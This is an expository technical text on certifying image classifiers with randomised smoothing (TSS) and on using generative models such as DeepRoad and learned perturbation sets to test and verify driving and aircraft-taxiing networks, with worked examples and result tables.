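A verifier's bounds usually become too loose to prove anything about a network as large as an ImageNet classifier. Randomised smoothing avoids this by building a new classifier, which runs the network on many randomly altered copies of a picture and returns the most frequent answer. Even if the network is erratic, the frequency of each answer changes slowly as the picture changes, and anyone can calculate how slowly without looking inside the network.

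Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) derived the standard guarantee for random noise added to every pixel. In *TSS* (transformation-specific smoothing), Li, Rimanic and colleagues (2020) extended it to brightness, contrast, blur, shifts, rotation and scaling.

### The certified radius

Let h(x) be the network's answer for picture x, and let ε be a random brightness change drawn from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The vote share of class y is

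q(y | x) = P(h(T(x, ε)) = y),

and the smoothed classifier returns the class with the largest share. Suppose that "stop sign" wins at least 90% of the votes on a seed image.

Now let the picture be brighter by α before it reaches the classifier. Each copy then has a total brightness change of α + ε, so the classifier votes on the same family of pictures as before, with settings centred on α instead of 0. High settings become more common and low ones rarer. At a setting z, the new density divided by the old one is

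exp(αz/σ² − α²/(2σ²)),

which grows with z. "Stop sign" therefore loses most if all of its votes come from the low end. A Gaussian variable is below 1.28σ with a probability of 90%, so in this worst case the network is right at every setting below 1.28σ and wrong at every setting above it. After the shift, a share of Φ(1.28 − α/σ) of the settings lies below that point, where Φ is the cumulative Gaussian distribution. This is more than half as long as α is less than 1.28σ.

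In general, if p_A is a lower bound on the winner's share, the answer cannot change for any shift smaller than

R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p_A),

in either direction. R is called the certified radius. If the tester also has an upper bound p_B on the share of the second class, the radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which can be larger. With σ = 0.4 on the scale from 0 to 1, a p_A of 0.9 gives a radius of 0.51. The result covers every brightness change up to 0.51, including those between any two tests.

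Nobody can calculate p_A exactly, so the program estimates it by counting votes. For brightness, contrast, blur and shifts, Li and colleagues used 100,000 random copies of each picture and a lower confidence bound with an error probability of 0.1%. The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 votes agree, the calculation behind the 3/n rule gives a lower bound on p_A of about 0.99993, which limits the radius to about 3.8σ. In one experiment, they tried to certify shifts of up to 100 pixels with a σ of 20 pixels. This required a radius of 5σ, so the certified accuracy was 0.0%, although the smoothed classifier was right on 70.0% of the unshifted pictures.

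### Which changes compose

The derivation relies on one fact about brightness, that two changes in a row amount to a single change:

T(T(x, α), ε) = T(x, α + ε).

Gaussian blur is also additive if its setting is the square of the blur radius. A blur of radius 3 followed by one of radius 4 equals a single blur of radius 5, because 9 + 16 = 25. Since the setting can't be negative, Li and colleagues draw it from an exponential distribution. For a p_A of 0.9, this gives a certified radius of 1.61 standard deviations, compared with 1.28 for a Gaussian distribution.

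Combining contrast and brightness changes is more complicated because doubling a picture's contrast halves the effect of a later brightness change relative to the picture. The program first lowers p_A to allow for this, then applies a similar formula with two parameters.

Clipping can break the property that successive brightness changes add up. If values are clipped at 1, a sky pixel at 0.9 that is brightened by 0.4 and then darkened by 0.4 ends at 0.6 instead of returning to 0.9. Li and colleagues left clipping out of their brightness and contrast experiments. Their certificates therefore cover images with pixel values such as 1.3, which an ordinary image file can't store, but not the clipped versions a camera would deliver. They suggest treating the clipping limits as additional parameters.

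Shifts raise a similar problem. Li and colleagues write that shifts compose, meaning that two in a row equal one combined shift, if the software fills the gap at the edge with mirrored pixels. With ordinary mirroring this isn't exactly true. A row of pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 shifted one place to the right becomes 1, 1, 2, 3, and shifting it back gives 1, 2, 3, 3 instead of the original row. The property holds if pixels that leave on one side re-enter on the other.

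Rotation fails because of interpolation, as a row of pixels shows. Shifting the values 0, 1, 0, 0 by half a pixel, mixing neighbours equally, gives 0, ½, ½, 0. A second half-pixel shift gives 0, ¼, ½, ¼, while a single whole-pixel shift gives 0, 0, 1, 0. Similarly, rotating a picture twice by 15 degrees blurs it more than rotating it once by 30. If the input is already tilted, the smoothed classifier votes on pictures that were not part of the original vote, and the derivation no longer applies.

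### Sampled angles for rotation

For rotation, TSS smooths with Gaussian noise on each pixel instead of random angles. Noise of this kind does compose with any other change to the pixels, so the formula gives a radius R in Euclidean distance between pictures. The program then proceeds as follows:

1. It rotates the seed image to a series of closely spaced angles.
2. At each angle, it runs the vote over noisy copies and calculates R.
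3. It calculates an upper bound M on the distance from any rotated picture in the range to the nearest picture in the series.
4. If every vote gives the right class and M is smaller than the smallest R, the smoothed classifier is right at every angle in the range.

The distances are small. With a σ of 0.5 and a p_A of 0.9, R is 0.64. A change of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of an ImageNet picture, alters each value by 0.4 grey levels, so the angles have to be very close together.

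To find M, the program makes extra rotated pictures in each gap between neighbouring angles and measures how far they are from the pictures at the two ends. It bounds the distance at the remaining angles with a Lipschitz constant calculated from the picture, much as DeepG does for single pixels. The program doesn't run the network on these extra pictures. For CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues give an example with 556 angles and 200 extra pictures per gap, which takes less than two seconds. Without the extra pictures, the same precision would require votes at about 111,000 angles.

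The votes take most of the time. With up to 10,000 copies per angle, 556 angles could require 5.6 million runs of the network. The program avoids many of these runs by moving to the next angle as soon as R is certain to exceed M, and by stopping work on the picture at the first angle that fails.

TSS also blackens everything outside the largest circle that fits in the picture, so the way software fills the corners has no effect. This removes about a fifth of a square picture, and the certificate applies only to a system that blackens the same area.

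In 2020, Fischer, Baader and Vechev had combined smoothing with a bound on the interpolation error, computed with interval arithmetic. Li and colleagues report that this method certified 22% of CIFAR-10 pictures for rotations of up to 30 degrees either way. On ImageNet the intervals were too loose and too slow to compute, so Fischer and colleagues estimated the error by sampling. The resulting 16% holds against an attacker who tries ten random angles, but not against every angle. A second version of their method starts from a picture that is already rotated and certifies that the answer matches the one for the upright original. This would suit a deployed system, which receives only the rotated picture.

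Pixel-wise smoothing for camera motion uses a similar method but samples camera positions instead of angles. It also needs a three-dimensional model of the scene, because moving the camera can reveal surfaces that the first photograph doesn't show.

### Accuracy with and without smoothing

Li and colleagues tested 500 pictures from each dataset. In the table, attacked accuracy is the lowest accuracy found by random and adaptive searches, each with 100 starting points. Without smoothing, ordinary accuracy was 88.6% on CIFAR-10 and 74.4% on ImageNet.

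| Change | Certified accuracy | Attacked accuracy | Ordinary accuracy | Attacked accuracy of the unsmoothed network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, brightness ±0.4 | 87.0% | 87.2% | 87.8% | 42.6% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 70.6% | 76.4% | 83.2% | 65.4% |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±30° | 63.6% | 69.2% | 82.6% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness ±0.4 | 70.0% | 70.4% | 72.2% | 18.4% |
| ImageNet, brightness ±0.4 and contrast ±40% | 61.4% | 68.4% | 72.2% | 0.0% |
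| ImageNet, blur with squared radius up to 36 | 51.6% | 52.6% | 59.2% | 8.2% |
| ImageNet, rotation ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 46.2% | 37.0% |
| ImageNet, scaling ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 50.8% | 49.8% |

Randomised smoothing works very well for brightness changes. It lowers accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images by about two percentage points, and the certified accuracy is so close to the accuracy under attack that the true robust accuracy, which lies between them, is known almost exactly.

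For rotation and scaling on ImageNet, the benefit of smoothing is doubtful. For rotation, smoothing lowered ordinary accuracy by 28 points, and a search found failures about as often as on the unsmoothed network. For scaling, the unsmoothed network was 13 points more accurate under attack. The likely cause is the pixel noise, whose standard deviation (σ) of 0.5 is half the range from black to white. Less noise preserves more accuracy but gives a smaller radius. Under the rotation set-up, reducing σ to 0.25 raised ordinary accuracy to 55.6% but lowered certified accuracy to 9.8%. Raising σ to 1 lowered both, to 32.2% and 20.0%.

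Some of the large gains elsewhere come from training rather than from the vote. Li and colleagues trained the networks inside their smoothed classifiers on randomly transformed pictures, but the unsmoothed networks had no such training. Testing a network with that training but no vote would have shown how much the vote adds.

No deterministic method in the comparison could certify rotations on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, DeepG proved 62.5% of pictures safe for rotations of up to 10 degrees either way, but only 10.6% for up to 30 degrees, taking about 1,000 seconds per picture. TSS certified 63.6% for the 30-degree range in 141 seconds per picture. The two methods used different networks, so the difference in their results reflects training as well as the proof method.

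### Using a smoothed classifier

A certificate for the smoothed classifier does not apply to the network inside it. The classifier in the earlier brightness example failed only for changes between 0.31 and 0.33. With a σ of 0.4, about 1.4% of the votes on the seed image come from that band, so the correct class easily wins and the smoothed classifier gets a certificate. If a car runs the original network once per frame, the network will still fail in that band.

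Certification happens once, before deployment, and can be slow. On one graphics processor, certifying an ImageNet picture took 45 seconds for brightness changes and 39 minutes for rotation. But every later prediction also needs a vote. To establish a majority with an error probability of 0.1%, the system needs at least ten votes, all for the same class. Ten consecutive runs at 6 milliseconds each take 60 milliseconds, but a camera recording 20 frames per second delivers a new picture every 50 milliseconds. Running copies in parallel helps, but if the leading class has only 55% of the votes, the system needs about a thousand of them. With fewer, it must sometimes decline to answer or risk returning a class that would lose the full vote. The certificate applies only to the class that would win.

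A steering network outputs an angle rather than a class, but the same derivation works for the median angle. If at least 90% of the random settings give an angle below 3 degrees, then after any shift smaller than 1.28σ, more than half still do, so the median stays below 3 degrees. A second bound of the same kind limits the median in the other direction. The 0.1% error probability would then apply to each bound separately.

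Researchers have also adapted smoothing to segmentation networks. Hashemi and colleagues object that it then has to add up guarantees for separate pixels. Their own method leaves the network unchanged, but rare settings may still change the output a lot. Smoothing, by contrast, covers every setting within the radius, and its guarantee depends on chance only through the estimate of p_A.

### Fog and other changes without a formula

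Smoothing requires a rule for how an image change's settings combine, or at least a bound on the distance between pictures. Fog or snow with varying depth and texture has neither in a simple form. GSmooth, a later method, trains a surrogate network to imitate such a change and computes the certificate for the surrogate. As with the wildfire project's blur model, the certificate applies to the original change only if the surrogate's error has a proven limit.

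A certificate for simple changes is no substitute for testing on realistic ones. Li and colleagues tested classifiers they had smoothed for a combination of blur, shifts, brightness and contrast on the strongest corruptions in the ImageNet-C benchmark. Average accuracy was 21.9%, compared with 18.3% for the unsmoothed network. The gain came mainly from blur, noise and pixelation, with accuracy on pixelated pictures rising from 19.6% to 55.6%. Accuracy fell from 24.0% to 18.0% in fog, from 16.0% to 13.8% in snow, and from 56.8% to 35.8% on brightened pictures, even though the certificate covered brightness.

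## Weather made by generative models, in tests and in proofs

No short formula describes snow or heavy rain, so the transformations covered so far either leave them out or imitate them with filters. In *DeepRoad*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) criticized DeepTest for simulating rain by adding lines to a dry picture, although real rain usually wets the camera and blurs the view. They thought DeepTest's fog looked like a dimmed picture mixed with smoke. If a network fails on such a picture, a tester can't tell whether the failure comes from a flaw in the network or from the unrealistic picture. Filters also can't produce a snowy road, because the asphalt, the verge and the trees each need a different change.

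The alternative is a generator, a network trained to output pictures. Testers use generators to make bad-weather pictures in bulk. Verification researchers attach a generator to the network under test and try to prove that the network is right on every picture the generator can make.

### Learning snow from unmatched photographs

DeepRoad uses an existing method called UNIT. It needs one set of dry road pictures and one set of snowy ones, but they can show different roads, so nobody has to photograph the same scene twice. For each kind of weather, UNIT trains an encoder, which condenses a picture into a list of numbers called a latent code, and a generator, which turns a code back into a picture. Both encoders write into the same latent space. Ideally, a dry picture and a snowy picture of one scene would get the same code, so the program can make a snowy copy of a dry picture x by combining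 the dry encoder with the snow generator:

snowy copy = G_snow(E_dry(x)).

Training minimises three kinds of error. The first is reconstruction error, which measures how much a dry picture changes when it passes through the dry encoder and the dry generator, and likewise for snow. The second, the adversarial loss, comes from an extra network called a discriminator, which learns to tell real snowy pictures from generated ones while the generator learns to make pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. (A system trained this way is a generative adversarial network, or GAN.) The third is the cycle loss, which measures how much a dry picture changes when it is converted to snow and back. Minimising it discourages the generator from replacing the scene with a different snowy road.

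The dry pictures came from the Udacity data. For each kind of bad weather, Zhang and colleagues took 1,000 frames from YouTube, apparently from a single video. The heavy snow video was 29 minutes long and the hard rain video 69 minutes. "Snow" therefore means the snow in one recording, with its particular camera and road. They also manually removed frames in which wipers crossed the windscreen, because these could have spoiled the generated rain.

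### Three steering networks in generated snow and rain

DeepRoad compares the network's steering angle on a dry picture with its angle on the converted copy, and counts an inconsistency if the two differ by more than a chosen limit. The comparison needs no human labels. Zhang and colleagues tested three Udacity entries, Autumn, Chauffeur and Rwightman, on pictures from two highway drives with 20,826 frames in total.

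| Weather | Network | More than 10° | More than 20° | More than 30° | More than 40° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | Autumn | 11,635 | 11,602 | 11,388 | 10,239 |
| Snow | Chauffeur | 4,839 | 2,105 | 1,093 | 653 |
| Snow | Rwightman | 334 | 115 | 45 | 14 |
| Rain | Autumn | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 | 5,279 |
| Rain | Chauffeur | 710 | 175 | 94 | 71 |
| Rain | Rwightman | 656 | 92 | 23 | 0 |

Assuming every frame of both drives was converted, generated snow changed Autumn's steering by more than 10 degrees on 56% of frames and Rwightman's on 1.6%. Autumn and Chauffeur had ranked above Rwightman in the Udacity competition, so a good rank on dry roads did not predict steady steering in generated snow. Rwightman's steering, though steadier than Autumn's, was not necessarily correct.

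In rain, every picture that changed Autumn's steering by more than 10 degrees changed it by more than 40. A network that was gradually failing to detect the lane should produce deviations of many sizes, so this looks more like a breakdown in how Autumn processes its input. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Autumn does badly because it has no memory of earlier frames. But Autumn's input is the optical flow, an estimate of how each part of the scene moves from one frame to the next, and DeepRoad converts each frame separately. If the generated texture changes between frames, the optical flow may include motion that isn't there. The error would then come from the generated pictures again, but it wouldn't be visible in any single frame. Rwightman's design is not public, so the comparison can't settle which explanation is right.

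### Rejecting unfamiliar pictures

DeepRoad also includes a check, which a car could run while driving, that rejects pictures unlike the training data. It passes each picture through VGGNet, a standard image classifier, and records the outputs of the middle layers, which reflect the content of the scene, and the correlations between those outputs, which reflect texture. A statistical method reduces these values to three numbers per picture. The program averages the new picture's distances to the 100 nearest of 600 training pictures and rejects it if the average is above a threshold.

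With a threshold of 2.5, the check rejected 100% of rainy pictures, 85% of snowy ones and 21% of sunny ones. At 20 frames per second, rejecting 21% of sunny pictures would mean about four false alarms per second. The experiment also used 600 new pictures at a time, which is half a minute of driving at that frame rate.

The check may not detect weather at all. The rainy and snowy pictures were real frames from YouTube, while the sunny ones came from the same Udacity project as the training data, so a check that only recognized the Udacity camera would have done just as well. A sunny YouTube video would have been a useful control.

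Zhang and colleagues judged their generated snow by eye, though they could have used the same distances to check whether it lies close to real snow. They printed examples so that readers could judge too, and call this approach straightforward but "less objective". They also considered a standard automatic score for generated pictures, but cite work showing that it gives little useful guidance.

### How a generator can change the right answer

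Zhang and colleagues concede that trees or cars may be missing from the generated pictures and that this threatens the metamorphic relation. If a stopped car vanishes from the lane, the correct steering may change.

The training method makes such changes likely in some cases. The discriminator compares generated pictures with the snowy set as a whole. If the snow video shows an almost empty road lined with firs, pictures from a generator that deletes cars and adds firs will pass as real more often than pictures from one that only adds snow. The cycle loss works against this, but it requires only that the original can be recovered, not that every object stays in place. Suppose the snow generator shifts everything 10 pixels to the left and the dry generator shifts everything 10 pixels to the right. The round trip returns the original picture, except at the edges, and each snowy picture looks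 real on its own, but the car appears to be in a different position in its lane. If the network correctly steers back towards the centre, the test will record an inconsistency.

People who checked pictures from Sinvad, another generative tool, found that most of the readable house numbers no longer showed the original digit. Nobody has reported a comparable check of DeepRoad's pictures.

Diffusion models, a newer kind of generator, don't need a separate converter trained for each kind of weather. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from pictures in many small steps. To edit a photograph, the program adds noise and then removes it, guided at each step by a text such as "the same road in heavy snow". Adding more noise allows a more thorough change of weather but preserves less of the original scene. The program can also protect part of the picture with a mask and regenerate only the rest.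 A mask over the road keeps the lane markings in place, but it also keeps snow off the road, where snow matters most for steering. Each picture typically takes many runs of a large network, while DeepRoad needs one run of an encoder and one of a generator.

With any generator, a tester can look at each reported failure and discard the picture if the lane has moved. Checking all 11,635 of Autumn's inconsistencies in snow is impractical, but a random sample would be enough to estimate the false-alarm rate.

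### A generator inside a proof

In a proof, the generator replaces a formula. It makes a picture G(x, z) from a seed image x and a latent code z. If f is the network under test, then f(G(x, z)) is one larger network. A verifier can fix x, let z range over an interval, and bound the output as it would for brightness or haze. ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak explain in *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) that this approach is appealing because no established mathematical model describes all the real pictures a system might encounter.

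The simplest case is a straight line between two latent codes, where only one number varies. If the generator and the classifier both consist of ReLUs and linear layers, the output along the line is made of straight pieces, and a program can check every point where two pieces meet, as in the earlier brightness example. Researchers have used such lines to check a classifier as a generated face turns from one orientation to another. The result covers only the pictures on that line, a very small fraction of what the generator can produce.

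Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, proved something more ambitious. They studied a network that steers a small aircraft along a runway at 5 metres per second, using a camera on the right wing. From each picture, the network estimates the distance p from the centre line and the heading error θ, and a fixed rule computes the steering angle:

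φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ.

Their generator takes four inputs: the true p and θ, and two latent numbers for everything else that may vary in the picture. The generator and controller together form a network that maps the aircraft's position to a steering angle, with four inputs instead of one per pixel. This makes a proof about the closed loop possible.

The program divides all positions and headings into small cells and uses a verifier to find the lowest and highest steering angle in each cell, over all latent numbers. For example, in a cell with p between 2 and 2.2 metres and θ between 0 and 1 degree, the steering angle might always lie between −2.5 and −1 degrees. For an aircraft with 5 metres between its front and back wheels, a simple one-second step then leaves the heading between −2.5 and 0 degrees and the distance between 2 and 2.29 metres. Every cell that overlaps this region is a possible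 successor. Working backwards from the cells off the runway, the program marks a cell as unsafe if any of its successors is unsafe. Cells that remain unmarked are proved safe, but marked cells are undecided because the overlapping regions include movements that the aircraft can't make.

Katz and colleagues proved that the aircraft stays on the runway and reaches an area near the centre within a few seconds. This holds for every picture the generator can produce, even if the latent numbers change arbitrarily between steps, a guarantee that the tests on fixed pictures could not have established.

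The proof required drastically simplified pictures. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, a 2024 follow-up, lists the steps. Colour pictures of 200 by 360 pixels were reduced to grey ones of 8 by 16, cutting the number of values from 216,000 to 128. Katz and colleagues first trained a convolutional generator, then trained a smaller network to reproduce its output, because most verifiers could not handle the original. The proof is therefore separated from the real runway by three layers of imitation: a flight simulator imitates the airport, the convolutional generator imitates the simulator's pictures, and the small network imitates the convolutional generator.

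The pictures also vary only modestly. The 10,000 training pictures show a 200-metre stretch of one runway. The two latent numbers are meant to represent what changes as the aircraft moves along it, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. The pictures include no rain or fog, and the controller's preprocessing gives them all the same average brightness.

### Learned perturbation sets

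Wong and Kolter proposed in 2020 to learn a whole family of changes from examples, which they called a perturbation set. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, describe the method and build on it. The training data consist of pairs, each with a clean picture and an altered version of it. An encoder condenses the alteration into a latent code, and a generator rebuilds the altered picture from the clean picture and the code. Two more networks, μ and σ, predict from the clean picture alone what the average code will be and how widely codes will spread. The perturbation set of a picture x is then

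S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + z·σ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ},

so δ limits how many standard deviations a code may be from the average.

Wong and Kolter proved that if the generator's training error on the whole population is small enough, then with high probability every real altered picture lies close to some picture in the set, for a suitable δ. Wu and colleagues warn that these conditions may not hold in practice. Another obstacle is that training requires paired pictures, so someone has to photograph the same scene in both kinds of weather. Even the paired photographs in ACDC don't match exactly, so a generator trained on them could learn to treat changes in traffic or camera position as part of the fog.

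Wong and Kolter used randomised smoothing, so their certificates hold with a stated confidence. Wu and colleagues wanted proofs that don't depend on chance, which meant solving a problem with the generator's last layer. This layer often uses the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. A verifier can split a ReLU into a few exact straight pieces, but not a smooth curve like the sigmoid.

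The solution is to refine the bounds only where they produce false counterexamples. Suppose the input to a sigmoid lies between 0 and 2, where the curve rises from 0.5 to 0.881. The straight line between these ends is a valid lower bound, and at an input of 1 it allows a pixel value of 0.690. If the verifier reports a failure that uses this value, the program computes the true value, 0.731, and runs the real network. If the failure disappears, the program replaces the line with two shorter ones that meet the curve at an input of 1, and tries again. This rules out the false counterexample and keeps the bounds simple everywhere else.

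This extended the proofs a little. For generated fog on CIFAR-10, with one pair of generator and classifier, the average largest provable δ rose from 0.273 to 0.287, while the average time for that δ rose from 34 to 141 seconds.

The next table shows how many of 100 correctly classified pictures the method proved safe, with up to 20 minutes for each.

| Pictures and change | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
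|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| MNIST, blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| MNIST, scaling | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| MNIST, rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| MNIST, shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10, brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| CIFAR-10, blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| CIFAR-10, fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

The proofs for fog are the new achievement, because the fog can vary across the picture and a uniform haze formula does not describe it. Brightness already had an exact formula, so learning it from examples only adds error. However, Wu and colleagues made their training pairs with synthetic fog, using code adapted from Hendrycks and Dietterich, so the generator learned to imitate a fog program rather than real fog. The phrase "real-world distribution shifts" in the title describes the purpose of the method better than it describes these data.

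A δ of 0.5 is also hard to translate into an amount of fog. The competition's version of the shear problem has 792 inputs, and a digit takes up 784 of them, so the latent code probably has eight numbers. If all eight must be within half a standard deviation of their averages, only about one in 2,200 randomly drawn codes qualifies. Some of the eight may barely affect the picture, in which case the proof covers much more of the visible variation than this suggests, but a δ of 0.5 is still far from covering everything the generator learned.

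Readers also cannot compare values of δ between generators. Wu and colleagues tested the same CIFAR-10 classifier in fog with two generators, and the average largest provable δ was 0.287 with one and 0.194 with the other.

They also compared four ways of training a digit classifier against shear. Adding the generator's pictures to the training data worked best. It raised the share of pictures proved safe at δ = 0.1 from 62.4% to 86.6%, and accuracy on generated pictures from 71.6% to 96.5%. This shows that training on a known change helps, but the same kind of generator made both the training and the test pictures. Testing on sheared digits photographed or drawn by other means would show whether the classifier had learned to handle shear in general or only the generator's version of it.

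Two of the other training methods produced networks with almost equal accuracy on generated pictures, 78.7% and 79.5%, but their certified shares were 37.0% and 73.8%. Wu and colleagues conclude that accuracy is a poor proxy for robustness. The network with the lower certified share may also just be harder to verify.

### Generators in the verification competition

Verifiers settled nearly all the problems in the three 2026 competition benchmarks that use a generator, but the properties they proved are narrower than the benchmarks' subjects suggest.

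LinearizeNN uses the taxiing network of Katz and colleagues. According to Ladner and colleagues, it checks whether the steering output stays within a margin of a simple linear model, not whether the aircraft stays on the runway. It also limits each latent number to the range −0.8 to 0.8, while Katz and colleagues trained the generator on values from −1 to 1. The proofs therefore leave out 36% of the combinations of latent values on which the generator was trained.

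In the cGAN benchmark, a generator takes a requested distance and four numbers for the surroundings, and draws a 32-by-32 or 64-by-64-pixel road scene with a car at that distance. A second network takes the picture and estimates the car's distance, and the verifier has to prove that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. The best tools proved this for 8 of the 21 problems and found counterexamples for 12.

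A counterexample here has two possible causes. The second network may have estimated the distance incorrectly, or the generator may have drawn the car in the wrong place. Nobody can tell which from the numbers alone, because the scene has no true distance apart from the one requested from the generator. The 8 proofs show only that the two networks agree, and since they were trained together, they could agree on a wrong distance.

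The benchmark also allows a small comparison between sampling and proof. SobolBox, which relies on search alone, found 10 counterexamples and received penalties for two incorrect results. It probably missed two failures, even though the networks have only five inputs.

### Measuring what the generator leaves out

An unrealistic picture in a test takes someone time to look at and discard. In a proof, a missing picture is more dangerous than an unrealistic one, because nothing draws attention to it. A generator that ignored z and returned the seed image unchanged would make every proof easy and worthless. Mode collapse, a milder form of this fault in which the generator produces only a few kinds of picture, is common in GANs. Katz and colleagues saw signs of it when they trained their small generator against a discriminator, and used the version that copied the larger generator instead.

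They also proposed a way to measure what is missing. For each training picture o with known state s, a verifier finds the distance to the nearest picture the generator can make for that state:

d(o) = min over z of ‖G(z, s) − o‖.

The distribution of these distances shows how well the generator covers the training pictures, so researchers can use it to compare generators. A verifier solves the minimisation, so the result doesn't depend on a lucky choice of z.

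Even if a real picture is close to a generated one, extending the proof to it would require a safety margin, because a network can react strongly to a small change. Suppose every real picture is within 0.5 of a generated one, and the controller's estimate of p changes by at most 2 metres per unit of distance. The estimates for the two pictures could then differ by up to 1 metre, and the proof would have to show that the aircraft stays on the runway despite errors of that size. A verifier could also check all small pixel changes around every generated picture, which would account for the same difference more directly but add one input per pixel.

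Katz and colleagues computed the distances on training pictures, which the generator had been fitted to match, and they assume that these pictures represent what the aircraft will see. New photographs would be a better test. If 300 photographs drawn at random from the intended conditions were all within 0.5 of a generated picture, then by the 3/n rule at most 1% of pictures from those conditions would be more distant, with 95% confidence. Doing this for snow or fog would require real photographs of that weather, with the car's true position in each.

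The distance also measures only what the generator leaves out. It doesn't show whether the generator makes pictures that could never occur, and a proof can fail because of those pictures alone. Nor does it show whether a picture generated for an aircraft 2 metres from the centre line matches that position. If the picture shows the view from 3 metres instead, the proof pairs the aircraft's position with the wrong picture.

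Wu and colleagues suggest that people check the generator's pictures and the verifier's counterexamples, and that developers then improve the generator and verify again. A counterexample is easy to check because it is a single picture. A successful proof covers infinitely many pictures without identifying any to inspect, so reviewers would have to rely on a sample from the generator and on photographs not used to train it.
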